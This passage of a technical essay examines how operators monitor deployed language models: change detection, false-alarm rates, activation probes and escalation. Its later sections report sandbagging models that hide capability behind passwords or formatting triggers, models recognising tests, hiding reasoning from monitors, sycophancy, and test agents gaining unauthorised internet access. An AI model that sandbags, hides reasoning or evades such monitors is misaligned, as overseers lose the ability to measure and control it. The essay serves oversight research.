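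Changes in the mix of users and tasks can also raise or lower the figure. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. If new users produced half of all turns and no long ones, the new 99.9th percentile would equal the old 99.8th, even if existing users worked exactly as before. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

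The model may be idle for much of a long run. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour run in which agents built 11 features for a phone app. The model was working for 26% of that time. Slower software tests would have made the run longer without making the agents more autonomous.

A more capable agent might also finish sooner. Anthropic's best evidence of improvement comes from outcomes rather than run time. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate still depended on grading.

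Turn length is also hard to compare with formal capability tests. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent ran. The longer turns most likely reflect a mixture of greater trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product, and improved models made some of that possible.

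### Token limits and capability

Latency, cache use and run length mostly reflect changes in effort, infrastructure and use. Token counts are more closely, though still indirectly, linked to capability, because the number of tokens a model is allowed to use affects what it can achieve.

Verma demonstrated this by changing only the maximum length of Qwen3-8B's answers to grade-school maths problems:

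| Maximum output tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The share of answers that reach the limit is therefore worth monitoring. If it rises sharply, the system may be failing at tasks the model could complete with a higher limit.

For dangerous capabilities, the bigger concern is a token limit that is much higher in deployment than in testing. AISI's hacking tests showed how much a larger token budget can improve a model's performance. An operator can compare the token budget in its safety evaluations with its heaviest users' token counts. If real runs use ten times as many tokens, the evaluation may understate what the deployed system can do, and the operator should repeat it with a larger budget.

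## Thresholds, false alarms and follow-up tests

Response times, token entropies and activation distances all fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so an operator needs a rule for how large a change justifies an alarm. In Xie's formulation, the operator combines the scores so far into one detection statistic and raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes a threshold. The operator sets the threshold using data from normal operation.

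The simplest rule checks each score separately against a threshold. This works for large changes, but a small, lasting change produces few extreme values, and nearly all the evidence of it is in scores that look ordinary. For example, if scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an update raises all of them by 0.5, the share above 3 goes from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 160.

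### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, collects that evidence. The operator specifies two distributions: f₀ for scores in normal operation, and f₁ for scores after the change it wants to catch. Each new score xₜ updates a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)))

The logarithm is positive if the score is more likely under f₁ and negative if it is more likely under f₀. The total can't fall below 0, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that would delay a later alarm.

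Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change would raise the mean to 0.5. The logarithm then simplifies to 0.5x − 0.125, and six scores might update the total like this:

| Score x | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added | −0.025 | −0.625 | 0.575 | 0.325 | −0.275 | 0.675 |
| Running total W | 0 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.900 | 0.625 | 1.300 |

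If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 scores on average, a threshold of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, is high enough. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the average amount added is negative before the change and positive after it. Here it goes from −0.125 to +0.125, so the total needs about 9.2 / 0.125 = 74 scores to reach the threshold. In general,

delay ≈ ln(average number of scores between false alarms) / D

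D is the KL divergence between the changed and normal distributions, which researchers also use to measure routing drift. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are δ standard deviations apart, D = δ²/2. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, reports his result that no rule with the same false alarm rate can have a shorter worst-case delay, at least when false alarms are rare.

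Under the formula, cutting false alarms from one per 10,000 scores to one per million lengthens the delay by only 50%. A shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

### Rare behaviour in an average

An average is much less sensitive when a change affects only a few requests. These delays all assume one false alarm per 10,000 requests:

| Change | D | Requests before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
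| Every score rises by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 74 |
| Every score rises by 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 |
| One score in 1,000 rises by 3, and the monitor tracks the average | 0.0000045 | 2 million |

In the last row, the average rises by only 0.003. The model handles about 2,000 of the affected requests before the alarm goes off.

An operator who knows what the shift will look like can detect it much sooner. If f₁ describes the actual pattern, in which 99.9% of scores are normal and 0.1% come from a bell curve centred on 3, D rises to about 0.00034 and the delay falls to roughly 27,000 requests. This version of CUSUM gives most of its weight to very high scores, so it relies on them being as rare in normal traffic as a bell curve implies. But real statistics often have more extreme values.

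Monitoring categories of traffic separately also helps. Suppose there are 100 equal categories, and all the affected requests fall in one of them, where they make up a tenth of the requests. That category's average rises by 0.3, and the alarm comes after about 205 of its requests, or 20,500 overall. The total number of false alarms stays the same, because each category receives only a hundredth of the traffic.

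A large service could wait for two million requests, but it would need a stricter threshold. At a million requests a day, one false alarm per 10,000 requests means 100 false alarms a day. Allowing only one a year lengthens the delay in the last row to 4.4 million requests, or between four and five days. A new customer or a school holiday could also easily move the average by 0.003, and more traffic doesn't average out these ordinary changes in use as it does random noise.

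Real traffic also breaks the assumptions behind these figures. Operators rarely know f₁, and successive requests in a conversation depend on each other. Tuned rules can also transfer badly to other models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for rules that were developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to long dialogues with two other models. CUSUM detected the drift in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on another score detected 11 and 16 respectively, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. Performance started to decline on the first turn, so the period used to define normal behaviour already included some of the decline.

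### What an alarm is worth when harm is rare

Nearly all of a monitor's alarms may be false, even if it is fast and sensitive. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that caught 94.7% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A language model acting as a judge caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. These percentages fit a test with 38 unsafe runs and 34 safe ones, in which 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms would have been correct.

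Now suppose a monitor with 95% detection and a 15% false positive rate checks a million requests, of which ten are harmful:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | About 150,000 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | About 850,000 |

Only about one alarm in 16,000 is real, and checking every alarm at a minute each would take 2,500 hours. The monitor is about as accurate as the one in *SafetyDrift*, but about half of the cases in that paper were harmful, compared with one in 100,000 here.

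If a share π of requests is harmful, d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000. Confirming a rate that low takes a large test. If a detector flags none of 300,000 harmless requests, the operator can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, which measures how unusual a request's activations are, flagged 12–22% of clean requests in its tests.

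Monitors that compare model versions raise far fewer alarms, but false alarms can still outnumber real ones when dangerous models are rare. Trait-space monitoring had a false positive rate of 2% on a test set in which 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. At a fine-tuning service where one job in 1,000 produced a dangerous model, that rate would mean about 20 false alarms for each real one.

### Testing for harm instead of change

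Some false alarms come from shifts that are real but harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid these by testing whether the model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses:

1. Before deployment, grade a sample of answers and compute an upper confidence bound U on the normal error rate.
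2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After deployment, grade answers as their correct labels become available. After each one, update a lower confidence bound L on the error rate since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

If the model got 10% of 1,000 graded answers wrong, U might be 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the operator can be confident that the error rate is above 17.5%.

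An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for step 3 because its false-alarm rate holds only if the operator checks the data once. An operator who ran a new test every day at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month, if the days were independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a lower bound that remains valid however often the operator checks it, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

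In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently cause alarms. Moving and slightly reshaping them did, although this distortion looked the mildest to a person. A monitor that measured how different the images looked could easily have ranked these distortions in the wrong order.

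The method needs true labels, which are scarce for open-ended conversation. To test how much machine-made labels can help, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model with one true label and 15 machine-made ones at each step, and started giving it harder questions at step 200. Its average error since deployment passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when they used only the true labels. With an improved way of weighting the machine-made labels, the alarm came between step 450, with labels from GPT-4.1, and step 509, with labels from the weakest model. These gains are modest, partly because a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half, a result cited in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026).

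Both methods also average errors over the whole deployment, so a long record of good answers hides a recent decline. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 answers, the average takes about 3,300 more answers to pass 15%. An operator should therefore restart the test after every known change to the system.

#### Doing without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs labels only before deployment. The method trains a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. It then sets a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones fairly well, and monitors the share of inputs whose estimated error is above it. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they rank most inputs roughly in order of their true error.

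The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that inputs with a high estimated error but a low true error do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on census data, training models to predict incomes in one US state and applying those models to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average estimated error instead detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

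Amoukou and colleagues note that any number correlated with error could replace the estimates, which would include token entropy. But an update to a language model can easily break this correlation, because it can raise entropy without changing accuracy. The method is better suited to detecting changes in the inputs to a fixed model.

#### Testing for dangerous success

All these tests detect rising error, so an improvement at hacking wouldn't trigger them. But the mathematics only requires a quantity with a fixed range, so an operator could count each successful hacking attempt as 1 and each failure as 0. The same alarm rule would then detect a rise in dangerous capability beyond the chosen tolerance.

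The labels would have to come from hacking tasks that the operator sets and grades, perhaps a few each day, which makes this version a small, continuous capability evaluation. Labelling random live requests wouldn't work, because if ten in a million are harmful, the operator would have to grade about 100,000 to find one.

### Adding a second stage

An operator can't grade everything, but it can decide what to examine more carefully by using a statistic that takes little compute. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a single calibrated threshold on a proxy score worked well compared with more elaborate statistical methods. It also warns that the quality of that score limits how well the monitor can work, and suggests targeted safety checks after an alarm.

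Take the same million requests with ten harmful ones. A cheap filter catches seven of the ten and flags 1% of the rest. A slower check then examines only the flagged requests. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly passes on 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the filter | 7 | 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the check | About 6 | About 10 |

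A person now has to read about 16 requests instead of 150,000, and more than a third of them are harmful. Because the slower check runs on only 1% of traffic, it can use up to 100 times as much computation per request without using more in total than the faster check would on all traffic. The drawback is that four harmful requests get through, including three that the slower check never examined.

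The last row assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of the filter's, which is often untrue. Both may flag a security professional's question about how a known break-in worked. The check is then most likely to make mistakes on the same harmless requests that the filter flags. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect hacking requests, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless questions about security. If all 10,000 of the filter's false alarms were such security questions, a check with a 14% error rate would leave 1,400 of them instead of ten.

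Shared blind spots reduce the detection rate less. The harmful requests that the filter catches are probably the more obvious ones, so the check may catch more than 90% of them. It still can't catch the three that the filter missed.

### Trained probes

The 14% figure comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to recognise one property. It reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to ask another language model. Unlike an activation norm or a distance from normal, it is trained on examples of harm.

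The results below compare Gemini 2.5 Flash with three probes. Lower is better in every column.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
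| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

The two older designs, an averaging probe and an attention probe, worked reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all of those in very long prompts, where the harmful request sat among large amounts of ordinary code. In the averaging probe, the ordinary code diluted the signal from the harmful request, just as ordinary requests dilute an average over many requests. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this didn't help enough when it was trained only on short prompts. Training it on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

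The selected probe instead scores every group of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest score. A longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

No design solved the problem of disguised attacks. For the last column, a language model rewrote each attack as part of a story, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. An operator who tested only on plainly worded attacks would expect to miss fewer than one in ten. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

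They also built a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattacks. On a million ordinary requests, the selected probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms, so it works better as a filter than as a reason to block users.

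McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a broader target in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so the filter in the hypothetical example is somewhat optimistic.

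The probe was trained on synthetic examples, while most of the test conversations came from people. Adding just 32 training examples from the setting where it would be used noticeably improved its performance. Operators should therefore expect to collect and label some of their own traffic, and probably to do so again when their users change.

They also found that adding a language model to the probe improved the results even when that model was worse than the probe on its own, so the two must make partly different errors. But their way of combining the two wouldn't carry over directly to live traffic. They sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, in test sets where half the conversations were high-stakes. If only ten requests in a million are harmful, the median request is harmless, and the doubtful cases are near the top of the ranking.

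### Re-testing the model and reading the conversations

Probes examine requests, so they can't show whether an update has made the model more capable. When fixed prompts or activation drift suggest that the model has changed, a better second stage is to repeat the relevant capability evaluation on the new version, with the same tools and token budget as before. If the old version solved 5 of 50 hacking tasks and the new one solves 15, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 5 to 7 could be, and the operator would need to run more tasks to tell.

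Human review suits cases where only a few requests are suspicious and their context matters. A reviewer can read the whole conversation and consider whether the user plausibly works in security. People can do this for 16 requests a day but not for thousands, and they see only the requests that earlier stages pass on. To estimate how much those stages miss, the operator can insert known harmful test requests and count how many reach the reviewer. Randomly sampling unflagged traffic wouldn't help much, because harmful requests are so rare that a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

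### Official guidance and who should act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a survey of the problem but no recommended thresholds. The survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories. These distinguish whether the service runs consistently, whether the system still works as intended, and whether it is secure against misuse. A latency alarm addresses only the first question, so normal latency does not show that the system works as intended or is secure.

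Workshop participants wanted baselines with agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They also said that correct answers to check against are often missing and that it is unclear what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. The NIST document leaves open one participant's question: "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to a plan for escalation. The institute, a think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators that an AI system may be escaping human control, including deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources, and "model and behavior drift", by which it means a gradual loss of alignment over successive deployments. Warning levels run from 0 to 5:

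- At level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator.
- Level 3 requires several real incidents with a consistent pattern.
- Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm.
- At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

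The levels depend on documented behaviour, so a jump in entropy or activation drift shouldn't raise the level by itself, but it is a reason to look for evidence that would. The institute also wants technical staff and executives to agree on their responses before a threshold is crossed, which is sensible because most alarms are ambiguous at first.

Xie lists possible responses, from recalibrating the monitor to an audit or the suspension of a feature. None of the three sources matches particular alarms to particular people. A reasonable division follows from what each signal can show:

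| Alarm | Who acts first | What they check | Response if the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency or cache misses | Engineers on call | Queues, hardware and recent software changes | Repair the fault or reverse the change |
| Token probabilities or routing on fixed prompts | Release team, or the provider if a customer finds it | Deployment log and the stored fingerprint of the weights | Repeat the evaluations that the change may have invalidated |
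| Activation drift after training | Safety team | Graded answers from the new version | Delay the release or restore the old version |
| One request flagged by a probe | An automated classifier, then a trained reviewer | The whole conversation | Block the request or restrict the account |
| More success on dangerous test tasks | Safety lead with authority to limit the service | A larger evaluation with full tools and budget | Restrict the capability or withdraw the model |

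Only the last alarm directly measures a dangerous capability, so it gives the clearest reason to restrict the service while the larger evaluation runs. For the others, the operator should decide beforehand how long the follow-up may take and what happens if nobody completes it.

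## Dangerous changes that leave the statistics unmoved

On most days a monitor raises no alarm, and an operator may take that as a sign that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on what share of dangerous changes the monitor would have caught.

### What silence is worth

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that an update has made its model dangerous. Its monitor has a 5% false positive rate and stays quiet. Let π be the prior chance of a dangerous change, d the share of dangerous changes the monitor catches, and f its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the update was dangerous after all is

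π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose 5% of changes are dangerous and the monitor falsely flags 5% of the safe ones. If it catches 60% of dangerous changes, the chance that an unflagged change is dangerous is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9025), or about 2.2%, which is less than half the original 5%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.9025), or about 4.7%, so the operator learns almost nothing when there is no alarm.

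| Dangerous changes the monitor catches | Risk after silence | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Waiting longer helps less than it seems to. A monitor usually misses a change because of what it measures, so it will miss the same change tomorrow. Suppose the monitor with a 10% catch rate always catches one dangerous change in ten and reacts to the other nine as if nothing had happened. The risk then starts at 5% and can't fall below about 4.5%, however long the monitor stays quiet. If the monitor instead had an independent 10% chance of catching the problem each day, 30 quiet days would lower the risk to about 1%.

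Safety reviewers already treat the absence of major incidents as evidence. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers say they would be less confident if the model had not already been publicly deployed for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable, because public use exposes a model to far more situations than any test does. An incident-free period is good evidence against harms that people would notice and report quickly, but weaker evidence against dormant behaviour or misuse by someone with every reason to hide it. METR was also counting incidents, which show harm much more directly than entropy or latency does.

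The rate at which runtime statistics detect real dangerous changes is essentially unknown, and it is probably low for several kinds of change.

### Capabilities that were already there

A model may have a capability that no one has yet elicited. Finding a prompt that elicits it does not change the weights or the software, so tests on fixed prompts will correctly show no change.

Evaluations may not find a dangerous capability before a model is deployed. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities without building more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was roughly on trend, partly because of extra information from Anthropic.

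Even with more access, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. Reviewers had extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If expert reviewers with that much data can't be sure, an operator is unlikely to find out from token counts.

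Some statistics might move once people start using the capability. Requests of the relevant kind could become more common, agents might work on them for longer before giving up, and the success rate estimated from token entropy might rise. Detecting these changes could help limit the damage, but it would not give warning before the capability was used.

Token counts may also be getting less useful for detecting these changes. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. If the same is true of other subjects, a model could complete a difficult step of a dangerous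 task with hardly any extra tokens.

### New tools around the same weights

Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and check its own work, can make an unchanged model more capable. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises AISI's finding that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing frontier capabilities. With tools such as search or code execution, agents are becoming more useful for parts of biological design and can automate some of them. A test that sends fixed prompts to the bare model would miss this improvement.

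A model can also get new access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. That connection turned a harmless exercise into a break-in without any change to the model. A monitor would probably have found nothing unusual in the model's entropy or activations until a real server replied.

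Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows that a scan can miss a serious incident. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs such as public IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the original scan gave that no other incidents of that severity were missed, mostly because the search covered so many more transcripts.

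When an operator adds a tool, several serving statistics should change. The tool's description lengthens prompts, the altered text causes cache misses, and agents make more calls and wait for results. But a calendar tool would have much the same effects as a hacking tool. If a customer builds the scaffold, the operator sees only longer prompts and more requests, as it would from any busy coding assistant. An up-to-date list of each agent's tools and network connections would be more informative than any of these statistics.

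### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluations can also fail because a model sandbags. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether experts could catch this. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had to identify those two. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

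| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, first phase | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-weight model to imitate an 8-billion one | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained a model to do badly at hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing harmful, but taught it to overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing harmful, but taught it to switch languages | 91% | 49% |
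| Yew | Nothing harmful, but added layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. The team's one correct classification in that phase, of Oak, was partly luck, because the team was more suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging, than of its hacking results.

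Cedar is a particularly hard case for token entropy because the red team trained it to match the smaller model's full log probabilities as well as its answers. An operator who estimated accuracy from Cedar's entropy would probably get a figure close to the smaller model's accuracy, which would fit Cedar's behaviour but greatly understate its capability.

A fixed-prompt test could show that Cedar's token probabilities differed from those of the original 70-billion-weight model. But the test would also flag Baobab and Maple. The red team gave harmless models odd habits partly so that the blue team couldn't win just by detecting fine-tuning.

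Latency probably wouldn't distinguish Cedar from Yew, though only one of them is dangerous. Cedar should take as long per token as a large model while giving a small model's answers, but Yew probably would too, because its extra layers still have to run.

Signals from inside the model did better. Probes trained to detect deception correctly pointed to Cedar on many tasks. Double negatives also set them off, though, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of activations also picked out a model that needed a password, but nobody had given that model distracting habits. Activation monitors in general become much less reliable when someone optimises inputs against them.

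The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers do this kind of training before measuring a model's capabilities.

The study's red team trained the underperformance in directly, which may make it harder to spot than sandbagging that arises by accident. But retraining might work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own than on one with a password. The study covered only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team, so its results can't provide a general detection rate.

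### Dormant behaviour and models that recognise tests

Oak is also an example of dormant behaviour, triggered by an ordinary formatting change. It did badly at hacking tasks when its tool descriptions used the normal four-space indentation, and well when they used two spaces. An engineer who changed the indentation could have unlocked the hacking skill without knowing it existed.

A fixed set of test prompts will not reveal a trigger it doesn't contain, however long the operator runs it. Activation distances measured on live requests are more likely to reveal the trigger, as Min and colleagues' tests showed, but only once someone uses it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

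A model could also respond to the testing situation itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without changing what it does, so Anthropic also checked more directly for an effect on behavior in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so we can't tell from these figures whether the tests made the model look safer than it is.

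Operators often record baseline runtime statistics during tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the baseline describes its test behaviour, and rerunning the same test prompts will keep reproducing that behaviour. Statistics from live traffic may differ from the baseline, but they would differ anyway because users ask different things, so a difference alone doesn't show that the model behaves differently outside tests.

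Reasoning length does seem to respond to observation. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. An operator could run the same tasks with and without such a notice and compare the number of reasoning tokens. A large gap would show that the model reacts to being watched, but not what it would do unwatched.

### AISI and METR on current models

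AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and it expects monitoring to become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated. For example, recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

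Most of this evidence concerns monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. As the text becomes less revealing, there is more reason to use statistics from inside the model, but they don't become more accurate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

A company's assessment of its overall risk may also miss a dangerous change. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that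 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, it is very important to notice when capability rises. Runtime statistics are poorly suited to this because they measure behaviour rather than capability. Anthropic says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

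### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had done well in evaluations and A/B tests, which compare how two groups of users respond to two versions. Some expert testers had misgivings, but OpenAI had no evaluation in its release process that measured sycophancy. It had also tested the update's changes one at a time, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

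The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI doesn't specify its internal signals, so it is unclear whether any runtime statistic changed. There is no obvious reason for latency or entropy to have changed, since a flattering answer can be just as long, fast and confident as an honest one. The Claude Code bug, by contrast, caused cache misses. Drift along a sycophancy direction in the activations might be a better warning sign, although Nghiem and colleagues found that a direction's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. User ratings, the easiest signal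 for OpenAI to collect, were misleading because people liked the flattery.

### The case for a weak signal

The same incident supports using weak signals. The testers' unease was vague and contradicted the numbers, but it was correct. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. One correct warning doesn't establish that such unease is reliable, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. But acting on this warning would have required only a delay and some more testing.

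Defenders of runtime statistics can make a similar argument. The numbers are almost free, and a signal that catches one dangerous change in ten is better than nothing if operators know what it misses and don't drop any other check because of it. The second condition matters a lot. Suppose an evaluation catches 60% of dangerous changes and a monitor catches 10%, both with a 5% false positive rate and independent mistakes. Starting from a 5% risk:

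| What the operator does | Remaining risk if nothing is found |
|---|---|
| Runs the evaluation only | 2.2% |
| Runs both | 2.1% |
| Relies on the monitor and skips the evaluation | 4.7% |

Adding the monitor to the evaluation hardly changes the remaining risk, but replacing the evaluation with the monitor more than doubles it. An alarm from the same monitor raises the estimated risk from 5% to 9.5%, which could well justify an unplanned evaluation. A weak monitor is therefore worth having to prompt extra testing, but operators should never test less because it hasn't raised an alarm. Even the small benefit in the second row depends on the monitor's errors being independent of the evaluation's. That may not hold for a model like Cedar, which could do badly on the evaluation and also have the token entropy of a weaker model.

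### The missing validation study

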